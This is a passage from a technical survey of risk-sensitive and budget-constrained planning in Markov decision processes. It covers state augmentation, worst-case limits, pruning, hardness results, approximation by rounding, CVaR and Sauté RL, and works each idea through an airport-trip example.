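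The average of that final reward is the expected utility of the original policy. A problem with a non-linear utility function has therefore become an ordinary MDP, in which the planner maximises an average. The standard backward calculation solves it. With T steps in total, the planner begins with the values at the end:

Z_T(s, w) = Û(w)

For t = T − 1 down to 0, it then calculates:

Z_t(s, w) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Z_{t+1}(s′, w + r(s, a, s′))

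Z_t(s, w) is the highest expected utility the agent can still achieve if it is in state s at step t with accumulated reward w. The action that gives the maximum is the one to take there. (The paper's printed algorithm has these time indices one step too low.)

To see why the rest of the history is irrelevant, consider two histories that reach the same state at the same step with the same accumulated reward w. The model is Markovian, so whatever the agent does next, the remaining rewards have the same probabilities after both histories. Adding them to the same w gives the same distribution of final totals, so an action that is best after one history is also best after the other.

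Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the value of a random choice is a weighted average of the actions' values and cannot exceed the highest of them. If any action it might select is worth −∞, so is the random choice. Some optimal policy is therefore deterministic.

This saves a lot of computation. A journey with 20 legs, each taking either 20 or 40 minutes, has more than a million possible histories but only 21 possible total times. The saving is smaller when different histories rarely have the same total reward, and the number of augmented states can then become too large to handle easily.

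The idea is older than its use with worst-case limits. Liu (2005) showed in *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives* that augmenting the state turns risk-sensitive planning into risk-neutral planning, and Ermon and colleagues build directly on that work. Ávila Pires and colleagues credit a 2011 paper by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott and mention a similar outline by David Kreps from 1977. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder in 2014. Several groups seem to have found the construction more or less independently.

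Ermon and colleagues did have to change one detail. Liu's version pays the agent at every step, by the amount its utility has changed:

U(w + r) − U(w)

These rewards add up to the utility of the final total, minus a constant. But with an extended-value utility function, an agent that has already breached the limit would next receive a reward of −∞ − (−∞), which is undefined. Giving the whole utility as a single reward at the end avoids this.

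### The airport trip with an 80-minute limit

Suppose no trip may take longer than 80 minutes and the traveller wants the shortest average time, so U is linear. Because the condition w > L is strict and times are in whole minutes, the designer sets L = −81. The planner starts with the two situations that can arise at the junction.

| Augmented state | Motorway | Local roads | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
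| Junction, 20 minutes used | −44 | −50 | Motorway |
| Junction, 40 minutes used | −∞ | −70 | Local roads |

If 20 minutes have passed, taking the motorway gives a total of 40 minutes with probability 0.9 and 80 with probability 0.1, an average of 44. Both totals are within the limit. If 40 minutes have passed, the total is 60 or 100 minutes. The 100-minute trip has a utility of −∞, so the motorway does too, even though it would be faster on average.

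At home, the agent has no choice to make. Its value there is the average of the two best values at the junction:

Z₀(home, 0) = 0.5 × (−44) + 0.5 × (−70) = −57

The best policy therefore takes the motorway only after a quick first leg, with an average of 57 minutes.

A policy that ignores how long the first leg took must always choose local roads to stay within the limit, because any chance of taking the motorway makes a 100-minute trip possible. That policy averages 60 minutes per trip, so keeping track of the time saves an average of three minutes.

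Because the inequality is strict, a trip of exactly 80 minutes would count as a breach if the designer had set L = −80. The motorway would then be worth −∞ even after a quick first leg, and the best average trip time would rise from 57 to 60 minutes.

The same method works for any utility function. With a 60-minute target, for example, it gives the start a value of 0.5, which is the best chance of success already found for this limit.

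### Discarding hopeless states early

In some augmented states, the agent can no longer meet the limit whatever it does. The planner can detect these states without working through everything that might follow.

It first calculates the max–min value d_k(s) for each ordinary state, which is the best total the agent can guarantee over the k remaining steps. These calculations don't involve the accumulated reward, so there are far fewer of them. The planner can then discard an augmented state whenever:

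w + d_k(s) ≤ L

If this holds, even the max–min policy could end at or below L, so the state's value is −∞. Otherwise, the max–min policy will keep the total above L from there on, so the value is finite. The test therefore discards exactly the states from which no policy can guarantee meeting the limit.

Ermon and colleagues apply the test while searching forward from the start, so the planner never generates the states that follow a discarded one. Suppose the car could make a 15-minute petrol stop before leaving home. The best total the agent can guarantee from home is −70, so after the stop it could guarantee only −85. That is below −81, so the planner can reject the stop without exploring either route.

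The same test shows when a limit is impossible. If no trip may take longer than 65 minutes, then L = −66. At home, w is 0 and the max–min value is −70, so the planner discards the starting state and the search ends immediately.

A simpler test works when rewards are never positive. Later steps cannot repair a breach, so the planner can give up as soon as w falls to L. *Saute RL* (2022) uses the same property for learning agents and keeps the remaining safety budget in the state. The max–min test detects a coming breach earlier because it also counts losses the agent can no longer avoid.

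According to Ermon and colleagues, adding a limit does not make planning more complex and can speed it up, because of the pruning. This is true if the planner has to track the accumulated reward anyway, as it does for most non-linear utility functions. It is less true for a linear one. For example, a planner that minimises average travel time needs to track how long the first leg took only if there is a limit.

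Even then, other features of a problem may require the planner to keep track of time. Ermon and colleagues mention Green Driver, a navigation app that models traffic lights. Because of the lights, the time a car spends on a road depends on when it gets there, so the planner needs to know the time under any utility function.

### Finding the safe actions first

When the utility function is linear, researchers in formal verification solve the problem in two stages. Randour and colleagues first work out which actions are safe in each augmented state. They start by treating every action as safe in states within the limit and no action as safe in states beyond it. Then they repeatedly remove any action that could lead to a state with no safe actions. When no more actions can be removed, they minimise the average cost using only the remaining actions.

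For the airport trip with the 80-minute limit, this removes only the action of taking the motorway after a slow first leg. The lowest average time using the remaining actions is 57 minutes, as before.

A rule about time can look like a rule about counting delays. In the commuter example, the commuter gives up on the train after three delays because waiting another three minutes would raise the worst case from 58 minutes to 61, past the 60-minute limit. The commuter is at the same station after every delay, so the decision to leave can depend only on the time already used.

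*Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) shows that the model restricted to safe actions contains every policy that meets the limit and no others. If the chance of a motorway jam rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the safe actions would stay the same, but the planner would choose local roads even after a quick first leg, because the total trip by motorway would average 52 minutes instead of 44.

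The list of safe actions doesn't depend on the utility function either, so a developer who sets the limit but lets users choose the utility function has to compute it only once. Ermon and colleagues' single calculation gives the same final policy, but it doesn't separate finding the safe actions from maximizing utility.

The order of the calculations also affects how many budgets one run can cover. In *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham maximise the probability of staying within a budget, and the state records the budget remaining instead of the amount spent. Searching forward from the start visits only the situations that can arise under one budget. Working back from the goal also solves the problem for every smaller budget, so a designer can compare many limits after one run.

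Hou and colleagues tested both searches on random problems with 10,000 ordinary states. With one goal state and a budget equal to the lowest possible average cost, the forward search took 17.6 seconds and the backward one 9.9. A standard method that updates every reachable augmented state in each round took 478 seconds. With 100 goal states and a quarter of the budget, the forward search took 14 milliseconds and the backward one 171. These problems had no worst-case limit, but the augmented states have the same structure.

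### Tasks with no fixed end

The backward calculation starts from the last step, but many tasks have no fixed number of steps. An agent may continue until it reaches a goal, and its total reward may then not be well defined. Liu and Koenig give the example of an agent that alternately receives +1 and −1 forever, so its total keeps switching between 1 and 0.

Ermon and colleagues avoid this by considering tasks in which every step before the goal has a negative reward and the agent stops at the goal. The total can then only fall, and a finite limit also puts a bound on the number of steps. Let c be the smallest cost of any step. After n steps without reaching the goal, the agent has spent at least nc. Once nc is at least |L|, it has breached the limit. It is therefore enough to plan for the following number of steps:

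T = ⌈|L| / c⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up. (The printed formula has L instead of |L|, which would make the bound negative.) On the airport trip, the shortest step takes 20 minutes, so with L = −81 the formula gives a bound of six steps. The trip has only two steps, but what matters is that a bound exists.

The termite-infested house from the discussion of one-switch utility is a better illustration, because its owner could keep retrying a failed treatment forever. The owner can pay $100 for a treatment that works with probability 0.25, $1,000 for a professional, or $10,000 to move. Without a worst-case limit, an owner who wants the lowest average cost repeats the $100 treatment until it works. This costs $400 on average, but the total has no upper bound.

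Now suppose the total must stay below $10,500, so L = −10,500. The formula gives a bound of 106 steps, and the max–min test lowers it much further. The owner can always end the problem by moving, so the best guaranteed total from the infested house is −10,000. Once the owner has spent $500, they can no longer meet the limit, so they can try the cheap treatment up to four times and must then move, for a total of at most $10,400. The owner cannot hire the professional, because a failure would raise the worst-case total to $11,000.

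The four attempts all fail with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%, and this policy costs about $3,440 on average. The limit makes the average cost more than eight times as high. If the owner couldn't move, no finite limit would be feasible, because any number of failures in a row would be possible.

With no deadline on the number of steps, the best action depends on the state and the accumulated reward but not on how many steps the agent has taken. An owner who has spent $300 faces the same choice however the money was spent. Ermon and colleagues point out that the worst-case limit also makes the calculation finite and exact. Without it, the accumulated reward can take infinitely many values, and Liu's method then generally needs some approximation.

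The bound on the number of steps fails if some steps have zero cost, because an agent could then repeat a loop of them forever without using up its budget. Hou and colleagues show that all the augmented states in such a loop have the same unused budget. Their planner can therefore finish computing the values in one loop before it moves on to the next.

In one example, an agent can move back and forth between two states without using any of its budget. Each round, it has a 12% chance of reaching the goal, a 60% chance of landing on a detour that its budget doesn't cover, and a 28% chance of returning to where it started. Its overall chance of success, p, satisfies p = 0.12 + 0.28p, so p = 1/6.

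Some tasks never end, and a limit on the total makes little sense for them. Bruyère and colleagues instead require a minimum long-run average reward per step, even in the worst case. If this minimum is zero, their agent spends a fixed number of steps following the policy with the best expected average, then adds up its rewards from those steps. If the sum is positive, it starts again. If not, it follows the policy with the best worst case for long enough to make up the loss, and then starts again.

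As the first phase gets longer, the chance of having to make up a loss shrinks exponentially, while the time needed to make it up grows much more slowly. In any part of the model where the agent can stay forever and meet the requirement, its expected average can therefore get arbitrarily close to the best average possible without the worst-case limit. This works because later gains can make up for earlier losses, unlike on a trip to the airport, where lost minutes can't be made up.

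### A test on a road network

Ermon and colleagues tested their method on the road network of San Joaquin County, California, which has 18,263 junctions and other nodes and 23,874 road segments. They used synthetic travel times. Each segment's travel time followed a Beta distribution, which lies between two fixed bounds, and the researchers divided it into finitely many values. The average travel time equaled the segment's length. The shortest possible time was between 0.5 and 1 times the length, and the longest was between 1 and 1.5 times the length.

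Every segment of this network has a known longest travel time, so an ordinary shortest-route calculation with those times gives the max–min value (the best guarantee) from each node. The researchers calculated the distribution of travel times exactly for policies that ignore the accumulated time. For the other policies, they estimated the distribution from 100,000 simulated runs.

The results with a linear utility function cover two pairs of start and destination. For one pair, a limit of 3,773 units of time improved the worst case and left the average unchanged. Without a limit, the planner had evidently chosen one of several plans with equally good averages, but not the one with the best worst case. For the other pair, a limit of 4,867 improved the worst case but made the average trip longer. Two pairs are enough to show that both results occur, but not how often a limit leaves the average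 unchanged.

The test with a risk-seeking exponential utility function also had a limit, set at 3,811 units of time. Arrivals in under 2,900 units became four times as likely, though they were still rare. The planner accepted a wider spread of travel times for this better chance of a very quick trip, and only the limit restricted how slow a trip could be. Combining a risk-seeking utility function with a limit may suit a courier who earns a bonus for exceptional speed but loses the contract after one very late delivery.

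The experiment shows that the exact method can handle a county-sized network. Ermon and colleagues don't report running times, so the experiment doesn't show how much work the pruning saves. It also assumes that travel times on different segments are independent, which is generous because real congestion tends to affect neighbouring roads together.

### When every policy breaks the limit

The method's serious weakness is that it cannot rank policies when none is feasible. The airport trip with a 65-minute limit shows how much information the planner loses in that case.

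| Policy | Chance of a breach | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the motorway | 0.10 | 2.5 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Always local roads | 0.50 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Motorway only after a quick first leg | 0.55 | 3.25 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Motorway only after a slow first leg | 0.05 | 1.75 minutes | 35 minutes |

These policies clearly differ, but all four score −∞. A program that compares them may simply return whichever it examined first.

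Hou and colleagues' approach corresponds to the fallback rule suggested earlier, which makes a breach as unlikely as possible and picks the last policy in the table. Ávila Pires and colleagues instead minimise the average size of the breach:

E[max(0, g − w)], where g is the lowest acceptable total

This average is zero exactly when the policy meets the requirement, so the rule finds a feasible policy if there is one and otherwise minimises the average excess. For the airport trip, it selects the same policy as Hou and colleagues' rule, with an average excess of 1.75 minutes. Max–min planning would instead choose local roads, which exceed the limit half the time but never by more than five minutes. The right fallback depends on whether a long delay is much worse than a short one. For a traveller whose flight closes after 90 minutes, local roads are better because they never cause a missed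 flight.

A fallback is also useful when the plan is feasible. Suppose the car has an 80-minute limit, but roadworks missing from the model make the first leg take 55 minutes. Local roads would bring the total to 85 minutes, and the motorway to 75 or 115. Both actions could now exceed the limit, so the planner scores both at −∞ and cannot rank them.

### Measuring the accumulated reward in use

An agent that follows one of these policies has to know its accumulated reward while it is working. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that researchers had overlooked this requirement. An ordinary agent with a fixed policy needs its rewards only during training, but an agent with an augmented state still needs them afterwards, even if it has stopped learning.

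A car can track time with a clock, but other rewards are harder to measure. Vamplew and Foale mention robots that learn to fold clothes or handle liquids with the help of thermal cameras, motion capture and other instruments, which may be unavailable or fail where the robots later work.

One example from the literature has two objectives, and utility is the smaller of the two totals. The first step gives 4 to one objective at random, and the agent then chooses which objective receives another 4. An agent that saw the first reward can always balance the two, for a utility of 4. One that didn't see it guesses wrong half the time and averages 2. If there is also an option that always gives 3 to each objective, the agent that didn't see the first reward should take it. The best policy therefore depends on what the agent can observe once deployed, so the designer has to plan for that from the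 start.

Vamplew and Foale suggest replacing missing rewards with a learned model's estimates. When the designer has set a worst-case limit, an estimate of the average is dangerous. Suppose a car has no working clock and records the average of 30 minutes for every first leg. With a 90-minute limit, it would calculate that a trip by motorway takes at most 30 + 60 = 90 minutes, and would always choose the motorway. One trip in twenty would take 100 minutes, and the traveller would miss the flight.

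To keep the guarantee, the car has to record the longest time the first leg could have taken, which is 40 minutes. It then always takes local roads and averages 60 minutes instead of 57.

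## When the problem is too large or the model has to be learned

Adding the accumulated reward to the state makes exact planning possible but can make the problem very large. On the airport trip, it only splits the junction into two augmented states. The San Joaquin road network has 18,263 nodes, so a planner that recorded time in whole units under a limit of 3,843 could need values for about 70 million augmented states.

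The increase depends on how many different totals can arise. McMahan and Zhu define the cost diversity, D, as the largest number of distinct accumulated costs at any one step. Suppose each of 20 legs could be delayed. If every delay lasts 20 minutes, D is at most 21. If the model records the delays so precisely that no two combinations have the same total, D is 2²⁰, or about a million, and each further leg doubles it.

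Hou and colleagues used eight standard test domains from a 2011 planning competition. In four of them, even the smallest problem was too large for a computer with 8 GB of memory, so they had to build smaller versions.

### Why a budget makes planning hard

McMahan and Zhu prove that maximising the average reward under an anytime constraint is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions and no uncertainty. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Whether one exists is the open P versus NP question.

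The proof encodes the knapsack problem, in which someone picks the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Each step of the plan offers one item. The agent can take it, which earns the item's value and uses up budget equal to its weight, or leave it, which does neither. The total budget equals the bag's capacity.

Suppose the capacity is 10 and three items have weights 6, 5 and 5 and values 10, 8 and 8. The first item has the most value for its weight, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others. The best plan is to take the other two, which are worth 16 together. Choosing at random can't improve on this, and the same is true under any anytime constraint.

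The proof treats value and weight as separate quantities, whereas minutes play both roles on the airport trip, so it doesn't apply directly there. But problems with a single quantity can also take a lot of computation. Hou and colleagues note that a planner that maximises the chance of staying within a budget needs an action for every pair of state and remaining budget. The number of these pairs can be exponential in the number of ordinary states.

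With two budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. Suppose an agent starts with 100 units of battery and no money, and must pay a bill of 100 at the end. Each job it accepts earns as many units of money as it uses of battery. The agent therefore has to choose jobs that add up to exactly 100, which is the subset-sum problem and is known to be NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu point out that this also rules out efficient approximation in general, because an approximate solution would still have to be feasible.

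### When costs have few digits

Hardness proofs concern the worst instances, so other instances may still be easy. The knapsack problem, for example, is easy when the weights are small whole numbers, because there are few different totals to track. McMahan and Zhu's exact method takes advantage of this by generating only the totals that can arise.

The algorithm starts with the initial state and a cost of zero. For each pair of state and accumulated cost, it considers only the actions that cannot push the total over the budget at that step, and adds every pair they could lead to. For the airport trip with a budget of 80 minutes, the possible totals at the junction are 20 and 40 minutes. If the total is 40, the algorithm rules out the motorway, so the only possible totals at the airport are 40, 50, 70 and 80 minutes.

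This test checks only one step ahead, so it allows the 15-minute petrol stop, which leaves no safe route if the first leg is then slow. The later backward calculation corrects this by giving the stop a value of minus infinity. The max–min test of Ermon and colleagues rejects the stop sooner but needs a separate calculation beforehand.

If each cost has at most k binary digits and the plan has H steps, then for a single budget:

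D ≤ H × 2^(k+1)

With 20 steps and six binary digits, there are at most 2,560 totals. With two such budgets, the planner must track pairs of totals, and the bound rises to about 6.6 million. The running time is proportional to D, so the method is efficient when costs have few digits and there are few budgets. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the running time is polynomial on any real machine, but McMahan and Zhu acknowledge that it can still be prohibitive.

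### Rounding the costs

A designer can also reduce the number of totals by rounding. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of some unit ℓ. Over H steps, the recorded total is then too low by at most Hℓ. To keep the error below ε, the designer sets:

ℓ = ε / H

For a trip with 20 legs of up to 60 minutes each and an acceptable error of 10 minutes, ℓ is half a minute. The planner then tracks at most 2,402 totals, no matter how precise the times in the original model are.

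Rounding down makes the budget look slightly larger than it is. The resulting policy's average reward is therefore at least as high as the best feasible policy's, but it can exceed the budget by up to ε. That may be acceptable when the budget is a target arrival time, but not when it is the fuel in a tank.

To stay within the true budget B, the designer can plan with B − ε instead. Any policy found this way meets the true budget, but it is only guaranteed to be as good as the best policy for the smaller budget, which may be much worse than the best policy for B. On the airport trip, a 10-minute margin turns the 80-minute limit into a 70-minute limit. The planner then always takes local roads, and the average travel time rises from 57 to 60 minutes. With an 11-minute margin, no policy meets the resulting 69-minute limit.

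McMahan and Zhu tested both versions on random knapsack problems. The exact method took about a minute with 15 steps. The rounded method solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds when it could exceed the budget by 10%, and in under a millisecond when it could use up to twice the budget. For problems with 10 to 50 steps, they also compared the version that may exceed the budget with the version that plans for a smaller one. The two earned similar rewards even in the worst of ten trials at each length, which suggests that the safety margin reduces reward only slightly on typical random instances. The reduction can be larger when there are only a few options, as in the airport trip.

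The running-time guarantee holds only if no single cost is extremely large compared with the budget. Without this limit, even this relaxed problem is NP-hard.

### Rounding the rewards instead

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, keeps the budget exact and puts the rounding error in the reward. The method finds the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a given average reward. Repeating this for different reward levels gives the highest level that the budget allows.

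The state now includes a demand, which is the average reward the agent must still achieve from that state onward. When the agent acts, it also assigns a demand to each state it might reach next, so that the weighted average of these demands is high enough.

Suppose the airport trip must average at most 57 minutes. One way to meet this limit is to require that the total average at most 44 minutes after a quick first leg and 70 after a slow one. Of the plans that meet both limits, the one with the lowest worst case takes the motorway after a quick leg and local roads after a slow one, and its worst case is 80 minutes. Another division sets the limits at 50 and 64 minutes, but the agent then has to take the motorway after a slow leg, which raises the worst case to 100 minutes, so the planner keeps the first division.

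Finding the best division is itself a knapsack problem when an action can lead to many states. McMahan's method goes through these states one at a time and rounds the running sum of their demands. This gives a policy within ε of the best average reward in a time proportional to:

H⁷ S⁵ A r³ / ε³

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and r is the largest reward for a single step. The bound is polynomial, so it answers a theoretical question that, for limits on the average cost, had been open for nearly 25 years. It is also very large, since with 20 steps and 100 states the first two factors alone come to about 10¹⁹. McMahan describes a way to speed up the method, but large problems would still need a much better algorithm.

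The approximation can bound its error in absolute terms if the rewards are not too large, or as a percentage if they are not negative. Travel times are negative rewards, so the error for the airport trip can only be bounded in minutes. The method handles one budget, which can limit the average cost, the worst-case total or the running total. It can't handle a limit on the probability of failure, because planning under such a limit can't be approximated efficiently in general unless P = NP.

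Both rounding methods maximise an average reward, so a designer with a non-linear utility function has to track the accumulated reward as well as the budget. This requires no extra tracking on the airport trip, where the two are the same number, but it does for a rover that has to gather scientific data on a limited battery.

### Storing a function for each state

A planner can also avoid listing every possible reward total. Koenig and colleagues describe functional value iteration, a method by Liu and Koenig that stores one function for each ordinary state. The function maps each possible reward total to the best achievable value, and the backward calculation works on these functions instead of single numbers.

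For the airport trip with an 80-minute limit and a linear utility function, the value at the junction after x minutes is:

V(x) = −(x + 24) if x ≤ 20; −(x + 30) if 20 < x ≤ 50; −∞ if x > 50

The agent takes the motorway in the first range and local roads in the second, and has no safe route in the third. These three ranges cover every possible first leg, whether time is measured in minutes or milliseconds.

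The number of pieces usually grows as the planner works backwards. The soft deadline of 60 to 90 minutes has three pieces: full credit, declining credit and none. Without a worst-case limit, the value at the junction has five:

V(x) = 1 if x ≤ 30; (60 − x)/30 if 30 < x ≤ 33; 0.9 if 33 < x ≤ 40; 0.03(70 − x) if 40 < x ≤ 70; 0 if x > 70

The agent takes local roads up to 33 minutes and the motorway after that. The function at home is the average of two shifted copies of this one, one for the quick first leg and one for the slow one, and it has nine pieces. After many steps, there can be so many pieces that the functions are no easier to store than a table.

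Piecewise linear functions let a planner approximate a complicated function from above and below with simpler ones. The error is at most the gap between the two approximations, so the designer can give up some accuracy to save time and memory. The planner can also simplify the functions as it goes to keep the number of pieces constant.

Hou and colleagues timed functional value iteration on random problems with 10,000 states, in which the agent maximised its chance of staying within a budget. The budgets in the table are multiples of the lowest possible average cost.

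| Budget | Functional value iteration | Standard method with a table | Hou and colleagues' backward search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24 seconds | 38 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 0.50 | 181 seconds | 146 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 1.00 | 1,307 seconds | 478 seconds | 9.9 seconds |
| 1.50 | 3,935 seconds | 941 seconds | 15.3 seconds |

Functional value iteration beat the standard method only at the smallest budget. The comparison is somewhat unfair to functional value iteration, because it can handle many utility functions while the backward search handles only targets, and because the standard method's times exclude building its table. Still, the specialised method is the better choice for a designer who only needs a target.

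Liu and Koenig later found an exact method for one-switch utility functions, which combine a linear and an exponential term. The exponential term dominates when wealth is very low, so below some threshold the best policy doesn't depend on wealth. The method finds this policy first and then works upwards, one range of wealth at a time. On a block-stacking problem with 162 states, it took 0.45 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for functional value iteration, although it isn't always faster.

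For the very risk-averse owner of the termite-infested house, the exact policy depends on how much they have already spent. They choose the $100 treatment until they have spent more than about $316, then the professional until they have spent about $1,482, and then they move. This means up to four $100 treatments, then up to two visits by the professional. The expected utility is about −12,600, compared with −17,000 for trying the $100 treatment twice and then moving.

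### Planning for the worst fraction of cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) would be harder to optimise without the threshold z in its formula, because the policy affects which trips count among the worst.

For a fixed threshold z, the planner only has to minimise the average number of minutes beyond z. This is an ordinary expected-utility problem, which the exact method solves by tracking the time used. The planner then divides the minimised average by δ, adds z, and picks the z with the lowest result. The table shows this calculation for the airport trip, covering the worst half and the worst tenth of trips.

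| Threshold z | After a 20-minute first leg | After a 40-minute first leg | Average excess | Result for δ = 0.5 | Result for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Motorway | Motorway | 14 | 68 | 180 |
| 50 | Local roads | Motorway | 7 | 64 | 120 |
| 60 | Local roads | Motorway | 2 | 64 | 80 |
| 70 | Local roads | Local roads | 0 | 70 | 70 |

For the worst half of trips, the best policy takes local roads after a quick start and the motorway after a slow one, with a CVaR of 64 minutes. For the worst tenth, the best policy always takes local roads, with a CVaR of 70 minutes. The planner can use the same plans for both cases because it uses δ only when comparing thresholds.

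*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) uses this approach for a family of risk measures. Its planner treats the threshold as a starting value for the accumulated reward. One backward calculation covers all starting values, and a grid search then finds the best one.

An earlier approach adds the risk level, instead of the threshold, to the state. To plan for the worst half of trips, it considers every way those trips could be divided between trips with a quick first leg and trips with a slow one. If 40% of the slow trips are in the worst half, the planner picks the route with the best average over the worst 40% of slow trips. It then reports the result for the least favourable division. This works for evaluating a fixed policy but not for finding the best one.

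To see the error, suppose roadworks make every trip with a quick first leg take 65 minutes in total. The least favourable division then contains 40% of the slow trips and 60% of the quick ones. The worst 40% of slow trips average 70 minutes by either route, so the method gives a CVaR of 67 minutes. No policy achieves this, because taking the motorway after a slow first leg gives a CVaR of 68.5 minutes and taking local roads gives 70.

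The method goes wrong because it fixes the division before choosing the route, but the route determines which trips are among the worst. The planner rates both routes equally, so it may pick local roads, the worse route. The calculations are exact, so a finer grid wouldn't correct the error.

### Learning with a remaining budget

All these methods require the probabilities in advance. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error. McMahan and Zhu show that a standard learning algorithm can solve the anytime problem if the state includes the accumulated cost and the agent takes only actions that keep it within the budget. The amount of experience the algorithm needs grows in proportion to D. The agent must also know which costs each action can have, or it can't tell which actions are safe. Learning a feasible policy without exceeding the budget during training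 remains an open problem.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, developed a more practical version for continuous states such as the angles of a robot arm. The agent observes the fraction y of its safety budget that remains. Each step with safety cost l reduces it:

y₀ = 1 and y₍ₜ₊₁₎ = yₜ − lₜ/B

While y is at least zero, the agent incurs the ordinary cost of its task. Once y falls below zero, it incurs a fixed penalty n at every step. If n = ∞ and a policy with finite cost exists, this is exactly the problem of doing the task as well as possible without ever exceeding the budget. Learning algorithms can't work with infinite costs, so n was set to a large finite number instead.

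The method changes only the agent's environment, so it works with many existing learning algorithms. On a task where the agent swings up a pendulum while avoiding certain angles, three algorithms used with the method stayed within the budget in every test run. Methods that limit only the average safety cost exceeded it in some runs. On a harder navigation task, Sauté RL also exceeded the budget in a few runs, though far fewer than the other methods did.

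An agent trained this way can also adapt to budgets it wasn't trained on. Apart from some outliers, agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within their budgets more reliably. A designer can therefore train one agent and set its limit later, much as one backward search can cover many limits.

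Including the remaining budget in the state helps on some tasks more than others. Without it, agents balancing a double pendulum became too cautious, left much of their budget unused and did worse at the task. On the swing-up task it made little difference, because every test started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget was similar from run to run. A designer who tested only the easier swing-up task could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't need to observe its budget.

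### What a finite penalty gives up

As n grows, the best achievable cost in the finite problem approaches that of the infinite one. Because this result covers only the limit and optimal policies, it doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will stay within its budget.

With any finite n, the agent may accept a breach that is sufficiently unlikely. Suppose the airport trip has an 80-minute limit with a single penalty for exceeding it. After a slow first leg, the motorway saves six minutes on average, but there is a 0.1 probability of a jam that would break the limit, so the penalty must exceed 60 minutes to deter the agent. If the probability of a jam were 0.001, the motorway would save almost ten minutes on average, and the penalty would have to be almost 10,000 minutes. A learner doesn't know this probability in advance, so its designer can't be sure that any particular penalty is large enough.

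A larger penalty isn't always safer in practice. Sootla and colleagues found that raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased the number of such runs again. They attribute the increase to numerical problems, because the ordinary costs in that task were between 0 and 1. The differences were small.

The penalty also depends on when the breach happens, because the agent receives a penalty of n for each remaining step. A breach near the end of a run therefore has a smaller total penalty than an early one, and discounting reduces it further. An infinite penalty would avoid both problems.

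Function approximation is another source of error, because a neural network that estimates values tends to smooth out sudden changes. The true value drops sharply where the budget runs out, so the network can overestimate the value of actions just before that point, where accuracy matters most.

Rare events may also be missing from the agent's experience. If the probability of a jam is 0.001 per trip, an agent that takes the motorway 1,000 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing one. It would then have no reason to avoid the motorway, however large the penalty for a jam.

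Testing after training can't fully make up for these weaknesses. Sootla and colleagues evaluated most of their policies on 100 runs each. A policy that exceeds its budget in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 independent tests. Their evidence therefore supports only a low failure rate for the pendulum policies, which they describe as safe with probability one.

The method does not prevent breaches during training either. The agent learns to avoid them largely by committing them and receiving the penalty, which Sootla and colleagues list among the method's limitations. These breaches do no harm in a simulator, but an agent learning on real roads would need another safeguard.

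### Different ways to discount

Since Sauté RL, researchers have used accumulated totals for other objectives. Moghimi and colleagues combine attitudes to risk with different ways of discounting future rewards. The usual exponential discounting reduces a reward by the same percentage for each step of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, the first step can halve the reward, while the tenth reduces it by only about 9%. An agent may then prefer $1 now to $1.10 one step later, but choose the $1.10 if both payments are delayed by a year.

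Each step has a different discount, so the agent has to track time as well as accumulated reward, and it rescales the accumulated reward at every step. The researchers illustrate this with a grid in which an agent chooses among six targets, numbered from nearest to farthest. Five each offer two equally likely payoffs, and one offers a guaranteed payoff. They calculated the best choice for three attitudes to risk, where λ is the risk aversion in exponential utility.

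| Attitude to risk | Exponential discounting | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Target 2: 70 or 0 | Target 1: 40 or 0 |
| Risk-averse, λ = 0.5 | Target 3: 40 or 10 | Target 5: 70 or 20 |
| More risk-averse, λ = 1.5 | Target 4: 20 for certain | Target 6: 40 or 30 |

All six choices differ. Changing to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose farther ones. Hyperbolic discounting penalises the first few steps heavily but later steps only lightly, so an agent that has rejected the risky targets nearby loses little by continuing to a safer one farther away. A designer who picks a discount rule for convenience may therefore change which risks the agent takes.

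For tasks without a fixed end, Moghimi and colleagues prove that an agent can follow its full preferences for a limited time and then switch to a simple risk-neutral policy, and they bound the resulting loss. This works because later rewards are discounted so heavily that a smooth utility function is almost linear over them. The argument doesn't extend to a worst-case limit, because even a tiny late loss can push the total below the limit.

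### Budgets for agents that never stop

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) considers an agent that runs indefinitely and has to keep its long-run average cost within a limit, without knowing the transition probabilities at the start. Like Sauté RL, the method adds a running total to the state. Here the total is the accumulated violation v, which falls whenever the agent incurs less cost than the limit allows.

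Instead of a sudden penalty, the agent faces one that changes gradually. Each step's reward becomes:

r + Φ(v) − Φ(v′)

Here v′ is the violation after the step. The function Φ is zero when there is no violation, curves upwards for small violations and is linear for large ones. Increasing the violation therefore lowers the reward, and reducing it restores what was lost. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the ordinary total reward minus Φ of the final violation. Because the slope of Φ has a maximum, no single step has an extreme penalty, which makes the learning guarantees possible.

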